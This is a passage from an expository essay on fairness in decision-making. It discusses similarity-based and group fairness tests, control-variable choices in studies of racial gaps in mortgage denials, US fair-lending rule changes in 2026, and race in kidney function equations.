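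Fleisher suggested that supporters might use a rough ranking that leaves some applicants tied, though it would restrain decision-makers less. Supporters could also deny that indecision means equal distance. In the formula, d only limits how unequally two people may be treated, so a committee that cannot compare two students could set the limit high enough to allow either choice. It would still have to choose a number, and Fleisher could reasonably ask where that number comes from.

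### Trusting the record or assuming equality

Much of the disagreement over d is about whether the available facts measure what they are supposed to measure. Friedler and colleagues separated the qualities a decision-maker would like to judge from the data it has. A university may care about grit, for example, but can see only a student's answers to a questionnaire about it. Nobody can observe such qualities directly, so everyone has to assume something about how they relate to the data.

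They described two assumptions, which they called worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the data are accurate apart from small errors. Under "we're all equal", groups have nearly the same distribution of the quality being measured, so large differences between groups in the data come from the way the world produced or recorded them. They noted research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT work differently for Black students. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that if the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same offense, that group's recorded reoffending will be higher even if its members reoffend as often as members of other groups.

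Friedler and colleagues then proved which method each assumption supports. If the data are accurate, a rule that treats people with similar data similarly also treats truly similar people similarly. If the groups are truly equal, a rule that gives them similar results does not discriminate between them. Each guarantee can fail under the other assumption. If the groups differ, giving them similar results penalizes the group that is better at the task.

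The scholarship committee faces the same choice. A member who trusts the exam will use d1. A member who thinks the three schools have equally able students will treat the differences between their average scores as distortion and subtract them, which gives d2. The second member could be wrong, since Ben's school might choose its pupils by ability. But Friedler and colleagues also allowed for a moral reading of "we're all equal", in which groups may really differ in achievement but the decision-maker should treat them as equal because the causes were beyond anyone's control. A study of the schools could refute the claim about ability but not this moral claim.

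### Binns's reconciliation

Computer scientists often present individual and group fairness as rivals. If an employer adjusts its software to invite equal shares of men and women to interview, a rejected man may find that women with similar qualifications were invited. Some researchers have looked for the best trade-off between the two kinds of fairness. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argued that they do not conflict in principle. Although individual fairness seems to rest on consistency and group fairness on equality, consistency gives no guidance until someone decides which features matter, and that decision draws on ideas about equality, such as the idea that people should not lose out through bad luck.

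He imagined an admissions panel comparing two groups, one of which has lower SAT scores. If the panel attributes the gap to unjust obstacles, it can require equal admission rates or use an individual measure that corrects for the obstacles. For example, if the obstacles lowered the disadvantaged group's scores by 100 points on average, a student from that group with 1500 counts as similar to a student from the other group with 1600. If the panel instead attributes the gap to free choices, it can compare raw scores or use a group test called calibration, which requires a given prediction to be equally reliable for both groups.

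| What the panel believes about the gap | Individual test | Group test |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from people's own choices | Compare raw scores | Equal calibration |
| It comes from unjust obstacles | Compare scores adjusted for group | Equal admission rates |

On this account, the real conflict is between the rows of the table. The man who lost his interview compares raw qualifications, which the employer considers misleading. They disagree about what caused the gap or about whether to correct for those causes.

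A theorem from Dwork and colleagues supports Binns here. They proved that, under their formula, the average chances of two groups can differ by no more than the average distance the members of one group would have to move to match the other group. Suppose the two groups' scores follow the same pattern, but every score in one group is 100 points lower. Once the panel adds 100 points to the lower group's scores, that distance is zero, so any rule that satisfies the individual test must also admit both groups at equal rates.

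Still, Binns's argument does not make the two kinds of test interchangeable. A panel that only requires equal admission rates could choose at random within each group, or choose the weakest applicants. A panel that adjusts the scores has at least ruled out treating similar members of the same group very differently. So two people who share a worldview may still have a good reason to prefer one test to the other. Binns is most persuasive about the source of the disputes. He accepted that the measures differ in practice, since equal rates are easy to check and a similarity measure is hard to find.

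Binns also denied that individual fairness treats people as individuals. Once someone has chosen the features, everyone who shares them gets the same result, so the formula generalizes about small groups. Räz replied that with enough features, no two people share a group, and the formula then allows a separate judgment on each person. But it also allows any judgment, so it does not assure anyone that the official has looked at their case.

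### Whether group tests avoid the choice

Some philosophers would rather not rely on similarity between individuals at all. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, asked how anyone could measure how similar two people are when predicting whether they will like the next James Bond film. A program could find the facts that predict best, but it might itself be unfair, and a second test would be needed to check it. Several programs may also predict equally well from different facts, and each would give a different measure of similarity.

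Eva argued that groups are easier to compare because they have base rates, the share of members with the trait being predicted. He proposed that the gap between two groups' average predicted risks should equal the gap between their base rates. If 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of another fail to repay their loans, their average predicted risks should differ by 10 percentage points.

This test avoids choosing d, but someone must still choose the groups and the outcome, and decide whether to trust the recorded rates. Eva set aside whether a score may reflect base rates that discrimination has produced, which is the question on which the two worldviews disagree. His test also needs an outcome that people can count. A lender can count unpaid loans, but the scholarship committee has no record of how many students at each school deserved to win. The test also misses a lender that swaps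 the predictions of good and bad borrowers within one group, because the group's average stays the same. Eva answered that other group tests, such as equal error rates, would usually catch this.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of group tests can certify fairness. A typical test checks whether some quantity, such as the share of people approved, has the same average in both groups. If the groups' data differ at all, some quantity will have different averages in the two groups, however many other averages match. For example, two groups may have the same average income but a different spread of incomes.

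The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any difference between the groups as a possible violation, including differences few people would call unfair, such as height among loan applicants. In data on COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, the difference that remained after the two most informative checks was too small to measure. But the theorem implies that somebody must decide which differences matter. Smola and Smola recommended choosing tests to suit the setting. They suggested that the most important test for a court may be whether a score is wrong equally often for each group, and for an employer, whether it selects the same share of each. Their framework excludes individual fairness and causal tests, which ask whether a trait made a difference to the decision.

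Dropping features does not avoid the choice either. A committee that drops the school average has adopted d1, even if it does not think of this as choosing a measure of similarity. Some researchers have gone further and tried to transform the data to remove every trace of group membership, so that any rule built on it would be fair. Smola and Smola proved that this destroys the data's usefulness whenever base rates differ between groups.

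For example, suppose 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B repay their loans, and a lender reduces each applicant's data to a single flag for a good risk. In both groups, the lender flags 80 percent of those who will repay and 30 percent of those who won't. This means the lender flags 60 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, so the flag is still correlated with group membership. The 10-point gap equals the 20-point gap in repayment rates multiplied by the 50-point difference between how often the lender flags people who will repay and people who won't. The lender can close the gap only by flagging both kinds of people at the same rate, which would make the flag useless for predicting repayment.

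A lender that wants a useful flag must therefore either flag a larger share of group A or flag equal shares of both groups and accept that a reliable borrower's chance of being flagged will depend on her group. People who trust the repayment records will tend to prefer the first policy, and those who blame the difference in repayment on past injustice will tend to prefer the second.

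## Mortgage denials: which facts about applicants to hold constant

Dwork and colleagues hoped that lenders would work under a public measure of similarity, but American mortgage lenders apply criteria that outsiders cannot fully see. Anyone who suspects discrimination therefore has to work backward from the decisions. Researchers agree that lenders turn down Black applicants more often than white ones, but disagree about which Black and white applicants to compare. They usually choose control variables, facts they hold constant so that they compare only people who match on them. This choice determines who counts as similarly situated, and it can make the racial gap grow, shrink or vanish.

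### Two studies of federal loan records

Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, most lenders report their mortgage applications to the federal government, along with each applicant's race, income and other details. The government publishes much of this information but withholds credit scores to protect applicants' privacy.

The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, analyzed about 2.4 million mortgage applications from the public records for 2019 (Martinez, 2021, *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*). The applications were for conventional mortgages, which the government does not insure, and came from people who wanted to buy a home and live in it. The reporters used a regression, a statistical technique that estimates how much each of several facts contributes to an outcome while holding the others constant. Its 17 variables included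 race, income, loan amount, the debt-to-income ratio (the share of monthly income spent on debts) and the loan-to-value ratio (the share of the home's value that the buyer borrows). Lenders had criticized earlier studies for leaving out these two ratios, which the government had only recently begun to publish.

Without any controls, 61 percent of Black applicants and about 75 percent of white applicants received conventional loans. Some of the others probably withdrew, so these figures are not denial rates. With the controls, the reporters concluded that lenders were 1.8 times as likely to deny Black applicants as similar white applicants. The figure was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants.

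These ratios compare odds, not probabilities. If lenders deny 10 percent of a group of white applicants, the odds of denial are 10 to 90. Multiplying them by 1.8 gives 18 to 90, which is a denial rate of about 17 percent. The distinction matters more for larger ratios. In the same model, the odds of denial for applicants whose debts took at least half their income were 46 times the odds for those with healthy debt ratios. The probability of denial could not have been 46 times as high, because lenders turned down about a tenth of white applicants with healthy ratios.

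Lenders objected that the reporters had left out credit scores and credit histories. In its *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending*, the Mortgage Bankers Association called these part of "the backbone of lending decisions". It added that the reporters had excluded government-insured loans, which are meant for people with lower scores and small down payments.

The objection about credit scores is serious. Among applicants for standard conventional loans, the median score of Black applicants was 35 points below that of white applicants, so the reporters were treating some people as alike who differed in something lenders weigh. The reporters answered that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which keeps the records, had found higher denial rates for people of color even with credit scores held constant. They also cited a survey of bankers in which almost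 60 percent said that high debt ratios worried them most, while only 10 percent said that low credit scores did. This evidence makes it less likely that credit scores explain the whole gap, but it doesn't show how much of the gap the scores explain.

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024), Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, who were economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, studied confidential federal records of nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. The applications were for refinancing as well as home purchases, and for government-insured as well as conventional loans. The data included each applicant's credit score and the recommendation of an automated underwriting system, a program that estimates a loan's risk and checks whether it meets a loan program's requirements. Three such systems, run by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac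 and by the Federal Housing Administration, handle most applications. They are not allowed to use race or neighborhood, but they do use some facts missing from the federal records, such as an applicant's cash reserves. Lenders can override their recommendations.

Lenders denied about 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white ones. The gap, 9 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded rates, shrank as the economists added controls.

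| Facts held constant | Black-white gap in denials (points) | Hispanic-white gap in denials (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3.1 |
| Automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Recommendation, credit score, debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, income, loan size, co-applicant, county and lender | 2 | 1 |

The economist Alicia Munnell and her colleagues used similarly detailed records from the early 1990s and found that a gap of about 8 percentage points remained after controls. Bhutta and colleagues attributed the improvement since then mainly to lenders' better compliance with the law.

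They also suspected that the remaining 2 points overstate lenders' bias. The race-blind systems were 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than white applicants with the same recorded finances, so the two groups must differ in ways that the records do not show. The economists then rated the strictness of the 100 largest lenders by how often each denied white applicants with given characteristics. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained racial gaps, and the least strict had almost none. One would expect this pattern if minority applicants more often fell short of requirements that the records leave out. The explanation has less support for Hispanic and Asian applicants, since the automated systems showed almost no unexplained gap for them, yet lenders denied them 1 to 1.4 points more often than comparable white applicants. Bhutta and colleagues reported the same range of 1 to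 2 points when they published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025.

The two studies cover different loans, so they can be compared only roughly. If lenders deny 8 percent of white applicants, The Markup's odds ratio of 1.8 implies that they deny about 13.5 percent of similar Black applicants, a gap of 5.5 points, compared with 2 in the other study. Credit scores and the automated recommendations probably account for much of the difference between the two gaps.

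### Whether a credit score should count

Bhutta and colleagues asked whether lenders treat applicants with the same recorded risks differently because of race, which American lawyers call disparate treatment. They did not ask why recorded risks differ by race. They noted that employment discrimination could lower people's credit scores by causing them to fall behind on their debts, and they claimed to measure only what lenders add to such earlier harms.

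The reporters had made a similar point about how the scores work. Researchers say that some facts used in scoring formulas count disproportionately against people of color. For example, a formula that rewards a long record of loans and credit cards favors people whose families have long had access to banks. During the years both studies cover, Fannie Mae's automated system did not consider whether applicants had paid their rent on time.

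Repayment records could test part of this complaint. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers with the same score, the score underrates them, and lenders who rely on it are making a factual mistake. But an accurate score can still reflect an injustice. Someone who loses a job through discrimination and misses payments may be more likely to miss payments again. Holding the score constant then shows whether the lender added to that injustice, while leaving it out gives a better idea of how much of the earlier injustice reaches people who want to buy a home. People will therefore want to control for the score when asking whether a lender broke the law, but may not when asking whether Black families have a fair chance of owning a home.

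Bhutta and colleagues held county and lender constant, so they compared people in the same county and people who applied to the same lender. If Black applicants more often live in counties, or go to lenders, with high denial rates for people of every race, the study does not count the part of the denial gap that results. This suits a study of disparate treatment, but it could hide some of what a study of unequal effects is meant to find.

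### Omitted and included variables

Lenders accused The Markup of omitted-variable bias, the error that arises when a comparison leaves out a fact that should count. Included-variable bias, a term from the law professor Ian Ayres, is the opposite error of holding constant a fact that should not count. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought researchers neglect this second error, and they explained it with a famous employment case in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (2019).

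In 1955, the Duke Power Company in North Carolina began requiring a high school diploma for its better jobs. According to the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state and 12 percent of Black men had finished high school. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that the requirement had little to do with how well people did the work and that it violated Title VII, although there was no proof that the company meant to discriminate. The ruling established the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be illegal if it harms a protected group without good reason.

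Suppose an analyst had tested the company for bias by comparing Black and white workers with the same education. If the company promoted everyone with a diploma and nobody without one, the analyst would find no racial gap in promotions at either level of education. The gap would disappear because the analyst had controlled for diplomas, and the workers were complaining about the diploma requirement.

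A lender's use of neighborhoods can be harder to judge than a diploma rule. Suppose a city has two zones, R and S, and 80 of 100 Black applicants and 20 of 100 white applicants live in R. The lender denies 30 percent of applicants in R and 10 percent in S, whatever their race.

| Applicants | Denied in zone R | Denied in zone S | Denied in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Black | 24 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 26 |
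| 100 white | 6 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 14 |

Without controls, the gap is 12 percentage points. The gap disappears if the analyst holds the zone constant, because Black and white applicants in the same zone have the same chance of a loan.

Whether that clears the lender depends on whether the zone predicts repayment among people whose finances otherwise match. If loans in R default often enough to justify the higher denial rate, an analyst who ignores the zone introduces omitted-variable bias and blames the lender for a difference in risk. If they default no more often than loans in S, an analyst who holds the zone constant introduces included-variable bias, and the lender is using the zone as Duke Power used the diploma.

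The risk in R may justify only part of the higher denial rate there. Suppose it would justify denying 15 percent of applicants instead of 30 percent. The lender would then deny 14 Black applicants (12 in R and 2 in S) and 11 white applicants (3 in R and 8 in S). Risk would explain 3 points of the original gap, and the lender's overreaction to the zone would explain the other 9. For such cases, Ayres proposed including the doubtful variable but capping its weight at the level the evidence justifies. Jung and colleagues liked the idea but thought that analysts would struggle to set and defend a cap for each variable.

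Controlling for neighborhood can also hide deliberate discrimination. American lenders and government agencies once refused loans in Black neighborhoods, a practice called redlining. An analyst who compared only applicants from the same neighborhood would have missed it. The Markup controlled for the percentage of white residents in the neighborhood, which may have made its estimate too low, but it also lacked credit scores, which may have made the estimate too high.

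### Controlling for risk alone

The economist Gary Becker suggested looking at what happens after the decision, which avoids having to choose controls. If lenders hold Black applicants to a higher standard, Black borrowers should repay more often than white borrowers. Economists call this an outcome test, and it can give false alarms. Jung and colleagues imagined white applicants who have either a 95 percent or a 50 percent chance of repaying, and Black applicants who have either a 99 percent or a 50 percent chance. If a lender approves everyone with at least a 90 percent chance, white borrowers will repay 95 percent of the time and Black borrowers 99 percent. The test then suggests a double standard, even though the lender applied the same rule to everyone.

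Their own method, risk-adjusted regression, controls only for the risk that the decision-maker is trying to judge. It has three steps.

1. Estimate each person's risk from all the recorded facts, including race. For a lender, this is the chance that the applicant would default.
2. Compare the decisions made about people of different races who have the same estimated risk.
3. Assume that the decision-maker also knew something the records omit, and recalculate the gap under a range of assumptions about how common and how important that fact was.

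In the first step, a fact such as the zone affects the estimate only to the extent that it predicts default, so the method in effect sets Ayres's caps automatically. The third step shows how large an effect a missing fact would need to have to explain the gap, though it cannot remove omitted-variable bias.

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they think the person has a weapon. They frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people. The researchers used the frisks from 2008 and 2009 to learn which facts predicted that officers would find a weapon. They then estimated the chance of finding a weapon on each person stopped in 2010 and 2011. The table gives the odds that officers frisked a Black or Hispanic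 person, relative to a white person.

| Facts held constant | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Almost all recorded facts | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk only | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The second row shows included-variable bias. Officers recorded reasons for a stop, such as "furtive movements", that were correlated with race but poorly predicted whether officers would find a weapon. Holding such reasons constant makes frisks based on them look justified. With risk alone held constant, the gap is larger than with no controls, because the white people police stopped were more likely to be armed. The researchers estimated that 2.7 percent of them had weapons, compared with 1.5 percent of Black people and 1.7 percent of Hispanic people. If officers had gone by risk, they would have frisked white people more often.

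In the third step, the researchers assumed that officers had noticed some unrecorded fact that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and the gaps remained. To check whether tripling was a severe enough assumption, they built artificial data with a known gap, deleted 20 of the recorded reasons for stops, and found that the range of estimates still included that gap.

The method assumes that risk is the only ground for the decision. Jung and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed out that a police department might frisk low-risk people more often in high-crime neighborhoods to deter others from carrying weapons. They therefore added location as a control, which gave the last row of the table. But someone has to decide whether deterrence is a legitimate reason. If it is not, controlling for location brings back included-variable bias. A single figure can also mislead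 when the gap between groups changes direction with risk. Police frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people among those at low risk, but less often among those at high risk.

Mortgages fit the method less well than frisks in some ways. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it turned down would have. Police records have the same gap for people officers did not frisk, but lenders choose more carefully, so the people they reject may differ more from those they accept. The method also takes no account of why someone is a poor risk. If an applicant's score is low because of past discrimination, and the lender treats her like any other applicant with the same risk, her treatment counts as fair under the method.

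The first step also uses race to estimate risk. Jung and colleagues defended this by noting that women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a formula that ignored sex would overestimate women's risk. But a lender that openly and accurately used race to estimate risk would pass their test, much as an insurer that charged women more for pensions could defend its prices as accurate. They designed the method to detect unjustified effects, so anyone looking for disparate treatment needs a different one.

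### Causes, proxies and explanations

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), by the computer scientist Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, tries to state directly which routes from race to a decision are acceptable. It uses causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each cause to its effects. In the zone example, one arrow runs from race to the zone, because segregation affects where people live, and another runs from the zone to the lender's decision. The analyst labels the facts along each route. A fact is a "resolving variable" if the analyst accepts race's influence on it as fair, and a "proxy" if it should not carry the influence of race into the decision. Unresolved discrimination exists if any route from race to the decision passes through no resolving variable.

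Kilbertus and colleagues took one example from graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The diagram shows no discrimination if women's choice of department is a resolving variable, but the same numbers may show discrimination if that choice resulted from unfair pressure on women.

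They also proved that no test based only on the data can settle such cases in general, because different causal explanations can fit the same records. In the city with two zones, the denial rates are 26 and 14 percent whichever label an analyst gives the zone, but an analyst who labels it as resolving will find no discrimination, while one who labels it as a proxy will. With a diagram, each analyst has to write this judgment down, where others can dispute it, whereas a list of control variables often contains the same judgment without any explanation.

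Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist, objected to the idea behind such diagrams in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). People testing for discrimination usually ask what would have happened to an applicant who was alike except for race. She argued that this reduces race to outward signs, such as skin color or a name, that could be changed while everything else stayed the same. In her view, race is a social position, and what it means to be Black in America partly consists of facts such as where one's family could live and how institutions have treated it. If so, those facts are not simply effects of race, and the idea of a Black applicant who matches a white applicant on all of them might not be well defined.

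She and the philosopher Lily Hu made a similar argument about sex in 2020. They objected that a causal diagram assumes an analyst could change the link between sex and, say, choice of department without changing sex itself. They argued that such links are part of what sex means socially, and that this meaning makes sex discrimination a special kind of wrong and not just an irrational preference. They wanted analysts to describe what makes up a social group and then argue openly about which parts of that description it is fair to act on.

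A defender of causal tests can reply that researchers do carry out such swaps. For example, they send employers pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment in which Donald Bowen and colleagues took real loan applications, changed the race and credit score, and asked AI language models to judge them. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical applicants.

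The reply succeeds for a narrow purpose. The experiment changes something clearly defined, a label on the application, and a model that responds to the label is treating applicants differently by race. Kohler-Hausmann knew of such experiments. She objected that they change only the signs of race, so they cannot show whether it is fair for a lender to use the zone, the credit score or anything else that goes along with the label. Jung and colleagues seem to have taken a similar worry seriously, since they wrote that it may be impossible to rigorously define the effect of race on a decision, and they claimed only to measure gaps between groups.

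### What American lending law requires in late 2026

American law uses both kinds of comparison. Someone who claims disparate treatment has to show that the lender acted on race, so it makes sense to hold constant every other fact the lender used, except any it chose as a stand-in for race. In a disparate impact claim, the question is whether the lender's criteria are justified, and an analyst who holds an unjustified criterion constant has assumed that it is justified. In 2026, federal agencies largely abandoned disparate impact in lending.

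The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and certain other traits. For decades, the rules that carry out the act, known as Regulation B, recognized disparate-impact claims, which are based on an action's effects. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB, which writes those rules, published a revision that removed every reference to such claims (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). The bureau reasoned that "on the basis of" does not refer to the effects of an action (KPMG, *CFPB Final Rules*, 2026). The revision took effect on July 21. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). Both moves followed the 2025 executive order that told agencies to give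 such claims low priority.

Suppose the zone lender turns down 26 percent of Black applicants and 14 percent of white ones, and the zone does not predict repayment. On the bureau's reading, the lender violates the act only if it chose the zones because of race. Proving that would require evidence of motive, which a comparison of Black and white applicants from the same zone would not provide.

The National Urban League, a civil rights organization, and an association of community developers sued the CFPB in a Massachusetts federal court on October 29. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them, points out that the old rule banned only practices with no legitimate business justification. The plaintiffs also object that the bureau narrowed a ban on discouraging people from applying, which had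 stopped lenders from avoiding Black neighborhoods when they opened branches or advertised. This was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. No court appears to have ruled on it yet, and Greenberg Traurig thought it unclear whether judges would accept the bureau's interpretation.

The rule does not change other laws. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. Some states, including Illinois and California, have their own laws on unequal effects. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance press release *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination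 Protections* (Smith, 2026).

New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block them the following September. The association's lawyers called the rules the most expansive in the country, Lee (2026) reported in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*. The association argues that the rules push lenders toward race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

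This argument is strongest for criteria that predict repayment but still produce a racial gap, as credit scores may. To close such a gap completely, a lender might have to treat applicants with the same score differently by race, although disparate-impact law has normally allowed criteria that a business can justify. The argument is weaker for a criterion such as a zone that doesn't predict repayment, because the lender can drop it without looking at anyone's race.

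## Race in the kidney function equation

Mortgage underwriting programs are not allowed to consider an applicant's race, but for about two decades American laboratories openly used race to estimate how well a patient's kidneys were working. The estimate determined, among other things, when a patient could start waiting for a transplant.

Doctors describe kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, in milliliters, adjusted for body size. A healthy young adult has a GFR of about 100, and doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease if it stays below 60. Measuring GFR directly takes hours, because a clinic has to inject a substance and track how fast the kidneys remove it. Laboratories therefore usually calculate an estimated GFR (eGFR) from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A high creatinine level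 suggests that the kidneys are failing, but a muscular person can have a high level with healthy kidneys.

In the United States, patients start to collect waiting time for a deceased donor's kidney when their GFR falls to 20 or below, or when they begin dialysis. The GFR threshold lets people join the queue while their own kidneys still work, so some never need dialysis. Waiting time counts heavily in who is offered a kidney. In 2021, the average wait was five years, and more than half of the people on the list could expect to die or come off it without a transplant, according to Coots, Linn and colleagues in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. Williams held that ill health is the proper ground for medical care, but a transplant program needs some measure of ill health to act on that principle.

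### Two men with the same blood test

Levey, Stevens and colleagues (2009), in *A New Equation to Estimate Glomerular Filtration Rate*, used data on 8,254 people whose GFR researchers had measured directly. They looked for the formula that best predicted the measurements from creatinine, age, sex and race. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, it is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if he is Black

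The multiplier raises a Black patient's estimate by 15.9 percent because Black participants had a higher measured GFR, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. Levey and colleagues described age, sex and race as "surrogates" for factors other than the kidneys that affect creatinine, chiefly muscle mass, on which they had only incomplete data. Most laboratories at the time were using an older equation with a larger multiplier of 1.212.

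In 2021, the same research group fitted the formula again without race. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, arrived at

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For women, both equations replace 0.9 with 0.7 and add a small multiplier.

Suppose two 50-year-old men, one of them Black, both have a creatinine level of 3.6, which is 4 times 0.9. In the 2009 equation, 4^−1.209 is about 0.187 and 0.993^50 is about 0.704, so the man who is not Black has an eGFR of 141 × 0.187 × 0.704, or about 18.6. The race multiplier raises the Black man's eGFR to 21.5. Under the 2021 equation, both have an eGFR of about 19.7.

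| Man of 50 | 2009 eGFR at creatinine 3.6 | Creatinine needed for an eGFR of 20, 2009 | 2021 eGFR at creatinine 3.6 | Creatinine needed for an eGFR of 20, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not Black | 18.6 (qualifies) | 3.39 | 19.7 (qualifies) | 3.56 |
| Black | 21.5 (does not qualify) | 3.83 | 19.7 (qualifies) | 3.56 |

The new equation also changed eligibility for patients who are not Black. A 50-year-old man who is not Black and has a creatinine level of 3.5 had an eGFR of 19.2 under the 2009 equation, so he could start building up waiting time for a transplant. Under the 2021 equation his eGFR is 20.4, so he cannot start until his kidney function gets a little worse.

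### How accurate the equations are

Inker and colleagues tested the equations on 4,050 people from other studies whose GFR had also been measured. The table shows the median error for each group, in the same units as GFR.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
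| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Some hospitals had stopped applying the multiplier and given every patient the estimate for people who are not Black (second row), which produced the largest error for Black patients. The 2021 equation halves that error but overestimates everyone else's kidney function. For Black patients, it is about as inaccurate as the 2009 equation, but in the opposite direction. The gap between the two groups' errors grew from 3.2 points with the 2009 equation to 7.6 with the 2021 equation.

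These averages are small compared with the errors for individuals. With each equation, at least 85 percent of estimates in both groups were within 30 percent of the measured value, a standard that doctors accept for many purposes. For someone whose true GFR is 20, any estimate from 14 to 26 meets that standard.

The test also provides little evidence about accuracy near the transplant threshold, since only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30. The result depends partly on how the studies measured GFR. When the researchers adjusted for differences in measurement methods, the 2009 equation's estimates were accurate for Black participants and too low for everyone else, though the gap between the groups stayed the same.

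A better option is to add a second blood test, for a protein called cystatin C. An equation that used both substances and left out race put more than 90 percent of the estimates in each group within 30 percent of the measured value, with smaller differences between the groups. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*. According to a later review, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, they found that leaving race out of creatinine equations caused systematic errors that persisted after they accounted for other influences on creatinine, so muscle may not fully explain the multiplier. With cystatin C, accuracy did not depend on race. But the test was not yet in wide use, and Inker and colleagues thought laboratories would need faster and cheaper ways to run it.

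A task force of two American kidney organizations nevertheless recommended that all laboratories switch immediately to the 2021 creatinine equation. It considered the equation's performance acceptable and noted that every laboratory could start using it right away. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted it unevenly.

Changing the equation also changes who is classified as having chronic kidney disease. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the 2009 and 2021 equations in a multiethnic European population. People of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin had kidney function estimates 3 to 5 points above those of people of non-African descent under the 2009 equation, and 9 to 10 points below them under the 2021 one. The 2021 equation classified more people of African descent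 and fewer others as having the disease, although the two equations agreed on about 99 percent of classifications.

### Correcting the waiting list

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American waiting list, banned race from eGFR calculations in 2022. In January 2023, it told transplant programs to correct the records of Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed. Programs had until January 3, 2024, to notify their candidates and submit all corrections (OPTN, 2024). A candidate qualified if an old test had given an eGFR above 20 with race included and would have given 20 or less without it (Organ Donation Alliance, 2023). The Black man in the example could have submitted his test result and had his waiting time counted from the date of the test.

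If a patient's kidneys lose 2 points of GFR a year, a multiplier of 1.159 delays the date his estimated GFR reaches 20 by about 16 months. OPTN (2023) found that the median correction to waiting time in the first six months was 1.7 years. Good Morning America reported on a woman who learned that her waiting time, which had started in April 2019, should have started in 2015.

HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* reports that 21,119 candidates had received corrections by the end of June 2025. It describes a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which examined the records of 181,314 candidates, 31 percent of them Black, and found that the policy was associated with a higher transplant rate among Black patients. The study was not a randomized trial, so other changes in the same period may have contributed, but one would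 expect a rise from a policy that moved thousands of people up a queue. In June 2025, OPTN's board considered a proposal to keep monitoring whether programs were making the corrections (Poff 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*).

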